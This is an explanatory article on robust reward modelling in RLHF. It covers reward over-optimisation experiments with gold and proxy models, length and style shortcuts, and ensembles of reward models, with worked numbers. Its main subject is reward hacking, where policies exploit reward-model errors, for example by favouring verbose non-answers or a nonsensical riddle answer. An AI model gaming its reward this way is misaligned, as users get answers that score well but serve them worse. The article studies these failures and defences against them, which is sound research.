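# Robust reward modelling in RLHF and what its extra models, data and training stages cost

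## What goes wrong when a language model is trained against a learned reward?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for bringing a language model's answers closer to what people want. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns from those comparisons to score any answer. The language model is then trained to produce answers that score higher. The method became prominent with OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022. In that work, human raters preferred a model of 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to one of 175 billion parameters trained without it, as Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) recall in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

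A reward model's score is an estimate of what people would think of an answer, fitted to a limited number of comparisons. Training pushes the language model towards high-scoring answers, including those that score high only because the reward model is wrong about them. Robust reward modelling tries to reduce the errors that a language model can exploit, for instance by combining several reward models or by adding comparisons that target known errors. Wang and colleagues note that these methods rightly focus on the reward model but typically need additional data, models or training stages. The baseline for counting those extras is plain reward modelling, in which one reward model is trained once on one fixed set of comparisons.

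### The three stages of RLHF

RLHF starts from a pretrained model, which has learned to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus. Developers first train it further on prompts paired with good answers to teach it to follow instructions, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, that developers go beyond this stage because good demonstrations are expensive to write and qualities such as tone or harmlessness have no single correct answer to imitate. People find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write the ideal one.

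The reward model is therefore trained on comparisons. A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked as chosen and one as rejected. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback, in which the prompt is a question about who is president of South Africa. The rejected response is only "Jacob Zuma". The chosen response names Cyril Ramaphosa, with a note that political positions can change and advice to check a recent source.

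To build the reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model, remove its output layer and put in its place a layer that produces a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, connects these numbers to people's choices. Write y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one. Then

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

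and training minimises the average over all pairs of

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

Suppose the reward model gives the chosen response 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1, so the implied probability that a person picks the chosen response is σ(1) ≈ 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73 ≈ 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the probability would fall to 0.27 and the loss would rise to 1.31, so training raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's. A model that cannot distinguish the responses scores them equally and has a loss of log 2 ≈ 0.693 on every pair, the same as random guessing. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so the comparisons do not fully determine the reward.

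In the last stage the reward model is fixed and the language model changes. In this role the language model goes by the name of policy, meaning a probability distribution π(y | x) over responses to a prompt. A frozen copy of the model after supervised fine-tuning, the reference policy π₀, marks the starting point. The usual objective is to maximise

average of r(x, y) over the policy's responses − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀).

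The KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average of log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) over the policy's own responses. It measures, in nats, how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. If the policy produces only a set of responses that together made up a thousandth of the reference policy's output, and keeps their relative frequencies, it has moved log 1000 ≈ 6.9 nats. The constant τ sets how heavily the objective penalises this movement. Under this objective, the best policy's probability for each response is the reference probability multiplied by e^(r/τ), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

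Suppose two responses to one prompt are equally likely under the reference policy and differ by one point of reward. Because of the exponential, the optimal policy produces the higher-scoring response about 7 times as often as the other at τ = 0.5, and about 22,000 times as often at τ = 0.1. These ratios are the same whether the extra point reflects quality or a mistake in the reward model.

In practice, developers approach this optimum with an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which samples responses, scores them and changes the policy in small, limited steps. Best-of-n sampling uses a reward model without changing the policy. It draws n responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score. The usual formula for its KL divergence from the reference policy, log n − (n − 1)/n, depends only on n and gives about 5.9 nats for 1,000 candidates. Mroueh (2024), in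 *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that the formula is in general an upper bound and states the conditions under which it is exact.

### A model in place of the human judge

Finding out when a rising score stops meaning better answers requires measuring true quality at many points during training. Human raters would have to supply a great many labels, because the differences are small and the measurements many. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoids the need for these labels with a synthetic design, in which a large "gold" reward model replaces the human raters. The gold model labels the preference pairs, a smaller proxy reward model trains on those labels, and the policy trains against the proxy alone. The gold model then scores the policy's responses, but those scores are never used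 in training. The experimenter can therefore track two rewards over the course of training, the proxy reward that the policy is trained to increase and the gold reward that stands in for human judgement.

Gao and his colleagues, then at OpenAI, used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the gold model. Their proxies had 3 million to 3 billion parameters, their policies had 1.2 or 6 billion, and all came from the GPT-3 family. They generated 100,000 comparisons, always marked the response with the higher gold score as chosen, and kept a tenth of the comparisons for validation. They set the KL penalty to zero in nearly all the reinforcement learning runs. These models are small by 2026 standards, but the design has become the usual one for studying this problem.

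The experiment's obvious weakness is that it uses a gold model in place of a person. Gao and colleagues note that it leaves out a further source of error, the mismatch between the labels and what people intend. For instance, raters can choose answers that merely look right. They also warn that reward models may be substantially correlated with one another. When the proxy and gold models share a mistake, the gold score keeps rising with the proxy score and the experiment records no harm, so the design is more likely to understate the problem than exaggerate it.

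The labels are also cleaner than human ones. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, note that human annotators typically agree with each other only 60 to 75 per cent of the time. They repeated the design with openly available models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model, once with clean labels and once with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong. They saw the same pattern, called over-optimisation, in which proxy reward kept rising while gold reward rose for a time and then fell.

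### Where the curves peak

Gao and colleagues found that two short formulas describe the gold reward as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence. The starting policy's gold reward is set to zero and gold scores are scaled to unit variance, so a gain of 1 is one standard deviation of the gold score. The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy's size and data. Roughly, α sets how steeply the gold reward rises at the start, and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that gain. Setting each formula's derivative to zero gives its peak, and the last three rows of the table use illustrative values for the constants.

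| | Best-of-n sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| Position of the peak | d = α/(2β) | d = e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α²/(4β) | β · e^(α/β − 1) |
| Whole gain lost | d = α/β | d = e^(α/β) |
| Illustrative α and β | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.6 and 0.2 |
| Peak with these values | KL of 4 nats, gold reward 0.8 | KL of about 55 nats, gold reward 1.5 |
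| Whole gain lost with these values | KL of 16 nats | KL of about 400 nats |

(A caption in the paper prints α/2β for the maximum best-of-n gold score; that expression is the peak's position, and the height is α²/4β.)

In the best-of-n example, the gold reward peaks at 0.80 with roughly 147 candidates. It falls to 0.76 with 1,000 candidates and to 0.53 with 60,000, although the proxy score of the selected response rises at every step. The reinforcement learning curve is much more sensitive to β because the ratio α/β appears in an exponent. Raising β by a fifth, from 0.20 to 0.24, moves the peak from 55 nats to 20 and lowers its height from 1.5 to 1.1. Modest differences in the quality of a reward model can therefore determine how long it is worth training against it.

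The two columns are not directly comparable because reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same change in reward. Reinforcement learning builds each step on the one before, while best-of-n sampling searches close to the starting policy. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against comparing different methods by their KL divergence. The two methods look much more alike when plotted against the proxy score.

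The team chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data on up to 1,000 candidates, and it held when they tested it on up to 60,000, about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot hold close to the start. Even so, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies it with some success to methods that train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold reward. Its error was half that of a curve quadratic in the KL divergence, but a curve quadratic in d fit about as well. The evidence therefore supports the rise and fall more strongly than the logarithm.

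In the 2022 experiments, β fell smoothly as the reward model grew, while a single value of α fit all sizes under reinforcement learning. Using a larger policy barely moved the peak in gold reward. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one because it started from a better position, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. More data helped after a threshold. With 2,000 comparisons, the validation loss was 0.686, barely better than the 0.693 expected from random guessing, and training on the same comparisons four times lowered it only to 0.684. With 8,000 different comparisons, it fell to 0.655.

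Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In a simplified model where the gold rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s, they prove that no policy can gain more than

s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence the policy may spend, M the number of comparisons and p the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Drift beyond about log(pM) nats buys nothing that the data can support. Since M sits inside a logarithm, ten times as many comparisons extend the useful drift by only about 2.3 nats. If the data supported 10 nats before, the ceiling on the gain goes up by some 11 per cent.

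The independence assumption is severe, because it means a comparison carries no information about responses outside the pair, whereas a neural reward model is useful because it generalises. Even so, the square-root-of-logarithm form explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variance in their experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. This suggests that collecting more labels of the same sort is unlikely to cure over-optimisation.

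### Why errors grow as the policy moves

Random error in the scores would not by itself make the gold reward peak and then fall. Suppose the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for high proxy reward then selects partly for noise, so each extra point of proxy reward brings only a fraction of a point of gold reward. That fraction is the gold variance divided by the sum of the gold and noise variances, which is never negative. If the noise has half the variance of the gold reward, the fraction is two thirds. Gao and colleagues conclude that a falling gold curve requires either noise with a different distribution or a proxy whose relation to quality breaks down outside its training data. They expect the breakdown to be mainly responsible.

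Their example is length. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model can learn that longer is always better, and a policy trained against it will keep lengthening its answers even when the extra length isn't useful. The South African pair fits this pattern, since the chosen answer is correct and also many times longer than the rejected one. This kind of systematic difference between the proxy reward and what people value is called misspecification.

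An inequality from probability theory, the Donsker–Varadhan bound, gives the general relation between drift and error. Let h(y) be the size of the reward model's error on a response to some fixed prompt, that is, the absolute difference between proxy and true reward. Wang and colleagues state the bound in this form, for every λ > 0:

average of h under π ≤ (1/λ) · [KL(π ‖ π₀) + log(average of e^(λh) under π₀)].

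This inequality follows from a more general fact. For any function f, the average of f under π is at most KL(π ‖ π₀) plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under π₀. Setting f = λh and dividing by λ gives the result. The last term depends only on the reference policy, so it stays constant during training, while the error that the inequality allows increases with the KL divergence.

Suppose, for example, that the reward model is exactly right on 99.9 per cent of the reference policy's responses and overrates the remaining 0.1 per cent by 5 points. The average error under the reference policy is 0.005, which would be hard to detect in a validation set drawn from that policy. If the policy shifts so that 10 per cent of its responses come from the overrated group, with relative probabilities within each group unchanged, the average error rises a hundredfold to 0.5, while the KL divergence from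 the reference policy is only 0.37 nats. The bound is exact here, because its right-hand side is also 0.5 at λ ≈ 0.94. If the policy moves entirely into the overrated group, the average error is 5 and the KL divergence is 6.9 nats.

The inequality limits the error, but the error need not reach that limit. A policy could in principle drift towards responses that the reward model scores accurately. Training against the proxy makes that unlikely, because it favours high-scoring responses, and overrated responses are over-represented among them. Mroueh uses this overestimation to bound the gold reward. If the proxy reward has tails no heavier than a normal distribution's under the reference policy, with variance parameter s², the gain in proxy reward cannot exceed √(2s² · KL), which is proportional to d. If the proxy also overestimates the gold reward by an amount that grows with the KL divergence,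 the limit on the gold gain has an added negative term proportional to a KL divergence, which gives it much the same shape as d(α − βd). Mroueh offers this as an explanation of the dip in the gold curves, but the growing overestimate is an assumption, so the bound explains the shape of the fall more than its cause.

A simpler bound applies when the signed error always lies within an interval of width w. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows that the average gap between proxy and true reward then changes by at most w · √(KL/2) as the policy moves. At 2 nats this limit reaches w, the largest change possible, so the bound is informative for small policy changes but adds nothing for a reinforcement learning run of tens of nats. When errors have heavy tails, the last term of the Donsker–Varadhan bound can be infinite, and *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that a small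 KL divergence then puts no limit on the gap.

### A riddle, scored twice

Gao and colleagues print sample answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", selected by best-of-n sampling with a 12-million-parameter proxy. Out of 10 candidates, the proxy selected "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it selected a sentence describing a tornado as "a swirling cloud of swirling air" with a jet that stirs up debris. That answer had a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34, and it was also selected out of 1,000 candidates.

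With 30,000 candidates, the selected answer described a pothole that lets water into its cavity and damages passing vehicles. The gold model scored it at 0.55, higher than the sponge answer, though few people who know the riddle would agree with that ranking. Results for single prompts follow the average curves only loosely.

Much of a current model's training avoids such judgements by using rewards that software can check. Preference-based rewards are still used for qualities that software cannot check. In *Rufus-Air*, an open training recipe from Amazon, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) begin reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards for reasoning and code. They leave RLHF to the last of eight stages, where they use it for open-ended quality and consider reward hacking a real risk.

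## Why can the same comparisons not simply train a more robust reward model?

A preference pair constrains only the difference between two scores, while a reward model has to score every response a policy might produce. Many reward functions therefore fit the same comparisons equally well but differ on responses the comparisons do not cover. Choosing among them requires something beyond the comparisons, which the extra models, data and training stages provide.

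For example, a linear reward model scores a response with a weighted sum of features of the prompt and response. The Bradley–Terry loss is then a logistic regression on the feature differences between chosen and rejected responses. Liu and colleagues explain in their survey that the comparisons identify the weights only along directions that change a difference in reward.

### Correctness and length

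Suppose the reward is w_c · c + w_l · l, where c is a response's correctness and l is its length above that of a very terse answer. In every training pair, the chosen response is one unit higher on both features, so the score difference is always w_c + w_l and the loss depends only on that sum. The loss keeps falling as the sum grows, so assume that training stops when the sum reaches 1. The weights (w_c, w_l) = (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) then all have a loss of 0.31 on every pair. Collecting more such pairs can't distinguish between these weights, because the loss on the new pairs depends on the same sum.

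Gradient descent from zero raises both weights at the same rate and ends at (0.5, 0.5). With these weights, a wrong long response (c = 0, l = 5) scores 2.5 and a correct short one (c = 1, l = 1) scores 1. If people care only about correctness, this ranking is backwards, even though the reward model ranks every held-out pair of the original kind correctly. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) likewise models the learned reward as a mixture of true acceptability and a spurious feature. In its two-point example, RLHF lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward looks predictive in training.

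| Weights (correctness, length) | Wrong, long (0, 5) | Correct, short (1, 1) | Correct, terse (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 2.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (0.1, 0.9) | 4.5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Average of these three models | 2.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Minimum of these three models | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| (1, 0), from a tied pair or a rule | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A tied pair supplies the missing equation. Raters might judge two equally correct responses equally good even though their lengths differ by d. Entering this pair once in each direction adds the loss −½[log σ(w_l d) + log σ(−w_l d)], which is lowest at w_l = 0. The original pairs constrain only the sum of the weights, so they also allow w_l = 0, and the weights become (1, 0). The tie is new information because the raters could have preferred the longer response.

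Training additional reward models can help without any new labels. Suppose that three reward models trained on the original pairs learn the weights (0.9, 0.1), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.9). Scoring each response by the lowest of its three scores gives the wrong long response 0.5 and the correct short one 1, so the correct response ranks higher. Averaging the three scores would still rank the wrong response higher.

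The minimum works here because one of the models has a length weight below 0.2. If all three had the weights (0.5, 0.5), the minimum would be 2.5 against 1, and the extra models would make no difference. Even with three different sets of weights, the minimum ranks the wrong long response above the correct terse one, at 0.5 against 0.1. Taking the minimum makes the score more conservative, but it does not establish that length is irrelevant.

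Developers can also fix the length weight at zero. This produces the same scores as the tied pair and needs no raters, but it relies entirely on the developers' belief about what people value. If people do value some extra explanation, the rule is wrong, but the original pairs still fit it just as well.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) prove a version of this in *RRM* for a preference that depends on a quality signal and an artefact, a property of the responses that is unrelated to the prompt. When the two are perfectly correlated, a model that rewards the artefact can make the same predictions as one that ignores it. Real correlations are weaker. If the chosen response is longer than the rejected one in 80 per cent of pairs, a reward model can reach 80 per cent accuracy by counting tokens (the units of text that a language model processes), but the other 20 per cent of pairs are evidence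 against that rule.

### What an exhaustive dataset would settle

In principle, a large and varied enough dataset would remove the ambiguity in the example. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) consider sequential decision problems in which a rater compares stretches of behaviour and errs at the rates the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. They prove that comparisons of all possible stretches determine the reward of everything that can happen. The rater's errors help because, over many repetitions, the share of votes for each option shows how much better it is, whereas comparisons without errors would show only the order.

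*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) states the same condition as a definition. A preference model is identifiable if an infinite, exhaustive dataset contains enough information to recover a reward that leads to the same behaviour. Comparisons of language model outputs are far from exhaustive, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 sequences of 100 tokens and raters compare only a tiny fraction of them. Skalse and colleagues note that when a system meets situations very different from those in its training data, the learned reward depends mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, its built-in tendency towards some solutions over others.

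Ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same outcome. For example, adding a constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt changes neither the Bradley–Terry loss nor the optimal policy. The length weight is harmful because it changes which response gets the higher reward.

### Five sources of misspecification

A shortcut is a feature, such as length or formatting, that correlates with preferred responses in the data but isn't what makes them better. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) study shortcuts in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy itself on preference pairs with the same kind of logistic loss. Their analysis assumes small score differences and splits the features into causal ones, which determine quality, and spurious ones, which do not. Even with unlimited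 data, the best fit generally gives the spurious features some weight. This can happen because chosen responses have more of a spurious feature on average, or because the feature correlates with a causal one and takes part of its weight. More data from the same source reduces the estimation error but not the error that appears when the correlation changes in deployment.

An important exception is when the labels follow Bradley–Terry probabilities computed from the causal features alone and the spurious features vary independently of the causal ones. The two effects then cancel, and more data drives the spurious weight to zero. Lasting shortcuts therefore come mainly from features that vary together throughout the data, or from labels that favour the spurious feature.

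Moya and colleagues also measured the effect in a synthetic task about choosing hotels. Price, distance and rating determined a hotel's value, while irrelevant attributes such as building age and lobby size correlated with that value in training. A language model trained with DPO chose correctly 92 per cent of the time on comparisons like those in training, 74 per cent when the correlation was suppressed and 64 per cent when it was reversed. In a separate test with small neural networks, accuracy under the reversed correlation stayed near 25 per cent as the dataset grew. Adding tied pairs recovered much of the loss in both settings. Rebalancing the data so that chosen and rejected responses have the same average style is a weaker remedy. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) does this and acknowledges that the model can still put weight on style because style correlates with content.

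Missing coverage is the source closest to the opening argument, and Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured it directly in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed, and then trained five reward models from each copy on the same data. On their two preference tasks, summarising Reddit posts and helpful dialogue, the 25 models at each size were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation of at most 0.8 percentage points. But two models from different pretraining runs disagreed about which of 16 responses was best more than half the time.

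Some of those disagreements may be near-ties between good responses. But models from other pretraining runs also scored the selected responses significantly lower than models from the same run did, and the gap persisted in larger models. Reinforcement learning on the summarising task reduced the agreement further.

Collecting more comparisons improves coverage only in the regions being sampled, and the logarithm in Aouad and colleagues' bound implies that even there the improvement is slow. The variety of the data also matters. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) compares preference data generated by a single pair of models with data from a pool of models and an external judge. The training statistics differed substantially, which the paper attributes to extra systematic signals in the single-pair data. More data from the same two models would contain the same signals.

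Random labelling errors do less lasting damage than systematic ones. Suppose one response is better by 1 point, so that raters who made no such errors would choose it 73 per cent of the time. Flipping a quarter of the labels at random lowers that share to 62 per cent and the fitted difference to 0.47 points. The better response still scores higher, and more data makes the ranking more certain. Systematic errors, such as a habit of choosing the more confident answer, do not average out, and with more data the reward model only reproduces them more precisely. Coste and colleagues saw over-optimisation even with entirely clean labels, so label noise cannot be its only cause.

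Disagreement between annotators can look just like noise. The modest agreement rates that Coste and colleagues cite could reflect careless labels, real differences in taste, or both. If half of the raters prefer a detailed answer by 2 points and the other half prefer a brief one by the same margin, the votes split evenly and a single reward model gives the two answers equal scores. Collecting more votes would only confirm the tie, so finding the two groups requires further information, such as a record of who cast each vote.

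A model class may also be too weak to represent what people respond to. More data cannot remove the resulting errors, but a larger model may. With the same data, the accuracy of Eisenstein and colleagues' summarisation reward models rose from 65.8 per cent at 220 million parameters to 71.4 per cent at 3 billion, and a single, still larger model reached 79.5 per cent. On helpful dialogue the range was narrower, from 66.7 to 71.5 per cent. The larger models may also have learned more from pretraining, so these figures do not measure capacity alone.

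More data of the same kind therefore fixes random label errors and gradually reduces the coverage problem within the range the sampling reaches. It does not fix lasting shortcuts, systematic labelling errors, hidden differences between annotators or a weak model class.

### Where the missing information comes from

The repairs in the example suggest that the information the comparisons lack comes from new labels, other models, or an assumption about which features should not matter.

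New labels are most useful where the existing data don't determine the reward. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robotics paper, uses statistical patterns in a person's earlier teaching to detect features whose value remains unclear, then asks further preference questions about them. Adversarial search and fresh comparisons of the policy's own outputs also provide such labels when people judge the results. The quality of those judgements limits what the labels can add. In a discussion under the LessWrong post *tie training can make dpo rlhf trained ais generalize better*, a commenter imagines raters who can assess only whether an answer looks good after careful inspection. The reply was that ties based on such inspection can reduce reliance on what looks good at a glance, but cannot take training beyond the careful judgement itself.

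An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, and differences between those scores can reveal responses whose score the training data did not determine. It does not reveal errors that all its members share. Eisenstein and colleagues show a real case where every member gave a positive score to a verbose reply that did not answer the request. This is similar to the example of three models that all have the weights (0.5, 0.5).

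Assumptions can enter through the loss, the architecture or the data. Liu, Xiong and colleagues build extra training pairs by matching prompts with responses written for other prompts. They label a response to the right prompt as better than one to the wrong prompt, and two mismatched responses as a tie. The method needs no new raters, but its labels come from a rule about what should matter. Ordinary weight decay also adds an assumption, because it favours small weights. Among all pairs of weights that sum to 1, (0.5, 0.5) has the smallest sum of squares, so weight decay selects the reward that fails in the example.

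The categories can overlap. For instance, when a stronger AI system labels new pairs, the labels are new, but the information in them comes from another model.

### When pretraining is enough

Plain reward modelling already has one source of information besides the comparisons, because the reward model starts as a pretrained language model. If pretraining makes correctness much easier to learn than length, the original comparisons may be enough to train a robust reward model.

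In the example, that advantage has to be more than twofold. If the pretrained features represent correctness a times as strongly as length, and gradient descent trains a linear reward on them from zero, the weights on c and l are in the ratio a² to 1, because a multiplies both the gradient and the feature. At a = 3 the weights are (0.9, 0.1), and the correct short response wins with a reward of 1 against 0.5. At a = 2 they are (0.8, 0.2), and the two responses tie.

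If the policy then learns to write wrong responses of length 20, a has to exceed about 4.4. So pretraining that is good enough for choosing among a few ordinary responses may not be enough for long reinforcement learning.

Tests of real models confirm that pretraining influences what the comparisons leave undetermined, though not always as developers intend. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had the models score single words as answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher, while Gemma-based models favoured words about relationships. In one pair of models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, the top answers were variations of "Freedom" for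 Llama and "Love" for Gemma.

The same difference appeared in the word probabilities of the underlying pretrained models. When Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models with different sources and amounts of preference data, they found the effect "surprisingly durable". Neither answer is wrong, so the result shows pretraining's influence more than any harm from it.

Pretraining is therefore enough when it strongly favours the intended features and the policy stays within the range where that advantage holds. Developers cannot check this on held-out pairs of the original kind, because (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) are equally accurate there. They need comparisons in which the features favour different answers, such as a correct short answer against a wrong long one. With a hundred such pairs, they could estimate the reward model's accuracy to within about ten percentage points, so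 testing for a known shortcut is much cheaper than collecting a new training set.

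## Do several reward models resist exploitation better than one?

Several reward models usually resist exploitation better than one, because a response that one model overrates may get an ordinary score from the others. This works only if the models make different errors on the particular responses the policy finds. A full ensemble of k models requires k training runs instead of one, and each model must score every response the policy produces.

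### The mean, the minimum and the variance penalty

Write r₁, …, r_k for the scores that the members give to the same prompt and response. Coste and colleagues compare three ways of turning them into one reward:

mean: R_mean = (r₁ + … + r_k)/k

minimum, or worst-case optimisation: R_min = the lowest of r₁, …, r_k

uncertainty-weighted optimisation: R_UWO = R_mean − λ · (average of (r_i − R_mean)² over the members)

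The last formula subtracts a multiple λ of the variance between members, so a response loses reward when they disagree about it.

Suppose the five reward models in an ensemble score a good response at 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2. Four of them score a bad response at 1.5, but the fifth, which has a flaw, scores it at 6. The mean ranks the bad response higher, at 2.4 against 2.0. The minimum ranks the good one higher, at 1.8 against 1.5, and so does the variance penalty with λ = 0.5, at 1.99 against 0.78.

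This caution can also lower response quality. If four members correctly score an unusually good response at 3 and the fifth wrongly gives it 0, its mean is 2.4, but its minimum is 0 and its variance-penalised score is 1.68. Both conservative rules then rank it below the ordinary response from before.

Taking the minimum also requires the members' scores to be comparable. The Bradley–Terry loss ignores a constant added to all of one prompt's scores, so each member can end up with a different constant. If one of two members scores every response to a prompt 10 points higher than the other, the minimum always comes from the lower member and the ensemble effectively has one member. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding η · (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))² to the loss, with η = 0.01, which pulls the two scores of each pair towards a sum of zero. The mean doesn't need this correction, because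 adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change how the mean ranks the responses.

### How correlated errors limit an average

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much averaging can achieve when the members' errors are correlated. If each member's error has variance σ² and the average correlation between two members' errors is ρ, the error of the mean has variance

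σ² · (1/k + ρ(k − 1)/k).

The ensemble therefore reduces variance as much as k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent members would. With ρ = 0.5, five members reduce variance as much as about 1.7 independent ones, and adding more members can't reduce it further than 2 independent ones would.

Selecting the highest-scoring candidate makes the ensemble's remaining error matter more. Suppose that error has variance v and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. Afrin and Shihab prove that the highest-scoring of n candidates is then overrated by at most √(2v · log n) on average, apart from any constant offset for the prompt. With 1,000 candidates and an error standard deviation of σ = 1 for each model, this limit is 3.7 for a single reward model and 1.7 for five with independent errors. If the models' errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, the limit is 2.9 for five models and stays above 2.6 however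 many are added.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) bounds the difference in expected reward between two trained policies by the distance between their reward functions under the starting model. It uses this bound to derive a rate at which an ensemble average improves. But as the ensemble grows, the average converges on whatever its members have in common, which is the gold reward only if their errors cancel out.

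Afrin and Shihab also give a short proof that disagreement between members cannot reveal a shared error. Adding any feature of a response, such as its length, to the true quality and subtracting it from every member's error leaves all the scores unchanged. The scores alone therefore cannot show whether longer answers are better or every member overrates them.

### Five fine-tuned members and noisy labels

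Coste and colleagues used a policy with 1.4 billion parameters and mostly proxy reward models with 44 million parameters. Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same preference pairs with the same settings. They differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights of the new output layer and the order of the data.

With best-of-n sampling on up to 12,500 candidates (about 8.4 nats of KL divergence), the ensembles ended with a gold reward about 30 per cent higher than the average single model when the labels were clean. With a quarter of the labels flipped, the gain was as much as 75 per cent. Ensembles that used the minimum score or a variance penalty showed no over-optimisation in either case, but those that used the mean score did over-optimise with noisy labels.

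Over-optimisation was harder to prevent with reinforcement learning. Under PPO with no KL penalty, taking the ensemble's minimum reward or penalising its variance reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of gold reward. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to prevent over-optimisation, and the policy then gained much less.

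Measurements during PPO suggest that the conservative rules helped by limiting how far the policy moved towards responses on which the members disagreed, where a single overestimate is enough to raise the mean reward. With noisy labels, the variance between members grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but only by about 20 per cent with a variance penalty of λ = 0.1.

The benefit persisted with proxy reward models of 1.3 billion parameters, almost the size of the policy. Adding a fourth member to the ensemble improved results noticeably, but adding a fifth helped very little. The experiment left out systematic labelling errors, which all members would learn from the same data.

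### Members with separate pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference labels for both tasks in the table below. They also had reward models from five separate pretraining runs, so they could compare two kinds of five-member ensemble. In one, the members shared a pretrained model and differed only in the seed for reward-model training. In the other, each member came from its own pretraining run.

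The table shows win rates for best-of-n sampling, with 64 candidates for summaries and 32 for dialogue. The win rate here is the percentage of prompts on which a larger T5 reward model scored the selected response above one from the reference policy. Each ensemble selects responses by the mean of its members' scores.

| Task and size of each reward model | One model | Five, shared pretraining | Five, separate pretraining |
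|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 68.5 | 70.0 | 72.1 |
| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2 | 81.4 | 85.0 |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.0 |
| Dialogue, 220 million | 72.7 | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| Dialogue, 770 million | 75.9 | 77.6 | 79.2 |
| Dialogue, 3 billion | 77.9 | 80.5 | 81.6 |

Separate pretraining helped more in every row of the table. The table also shows that one larger model can match or beat an ensemble. Five separately pretrained models of 770 million parameters each (3.85 billion in total) did about as well on summaries as one model of 3 billion, and slightly better on dialogue. Five of the smallest models did much worse on summaries than one model of 770 million, though they have more parameters in total.

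The differences grew under reinforcement learning. On dialogue with the smallest reward models, halving the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.025 lowered the larger model's score for a policy trained on a single reward model from 1.03 to −0.35. The score fell from 1.50 to 0.04 when the policy trained on an ensemble of five reward models that shared a pretraining run, and only from 1.75 to 1.22 when the five were pretrained separately.

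With larger reward models, the separately pretrained ensembles showed no such fall. But the judge was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it could make the same errors. For the largest reward models, Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a Google language model not trained on those data, as a judge. With PaLM 2 as the judge, win rates declined more often as the policy moved away from its starting point.

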